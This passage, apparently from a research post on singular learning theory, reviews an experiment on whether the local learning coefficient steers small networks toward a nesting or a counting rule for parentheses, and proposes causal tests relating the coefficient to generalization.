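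| More "almost nested" strings | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, more for nesting | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. This is the best evidence so far that the LLC can influence which solution training finds. The other dataset also moved the networks in the intended direction, but it did not affect the LLC as planned. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, was less accurate for the larger changes they made.

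The experiment does not show that a lower LLC means better generalization. Giving the counting rule the relatively lower LLC reduced accuracy on the omitted strings almost to zero. Both rules work perfectly on new strings of the same kind as the training data, so there is no difference in ordinary test error for the LLC to predict.

The data may also have affected training in other ways. An "almost nested" string is correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and both rules reject it. A network that counts must count precisely to reject it, so training on many such strings could teach a network to count regardless of any change in the LLC. A stronger test would use several unrelated kinds of strings with the same predicted effect on the LLC. If the LLC is what matters, each kind should shift the networks by about the same amount.

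That reasoning applies to ordinary test performance too. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* points out that, in a simple causal model, the causal predictor holds up best across all possible interventions. Entropy-SGD, smaller batches and higher learning rates all seem to lower the LLC, by quite different means. If a lower LLC improves generalization, then with training loss matched, the same drop in LLC should narrow the generalization gap by a similar amount, whichever method produced it. Lau and colleagues have already trained 80 networks with entropy-SGD, and repeating that experiment while measuring test accuracy would be an easy place to start.
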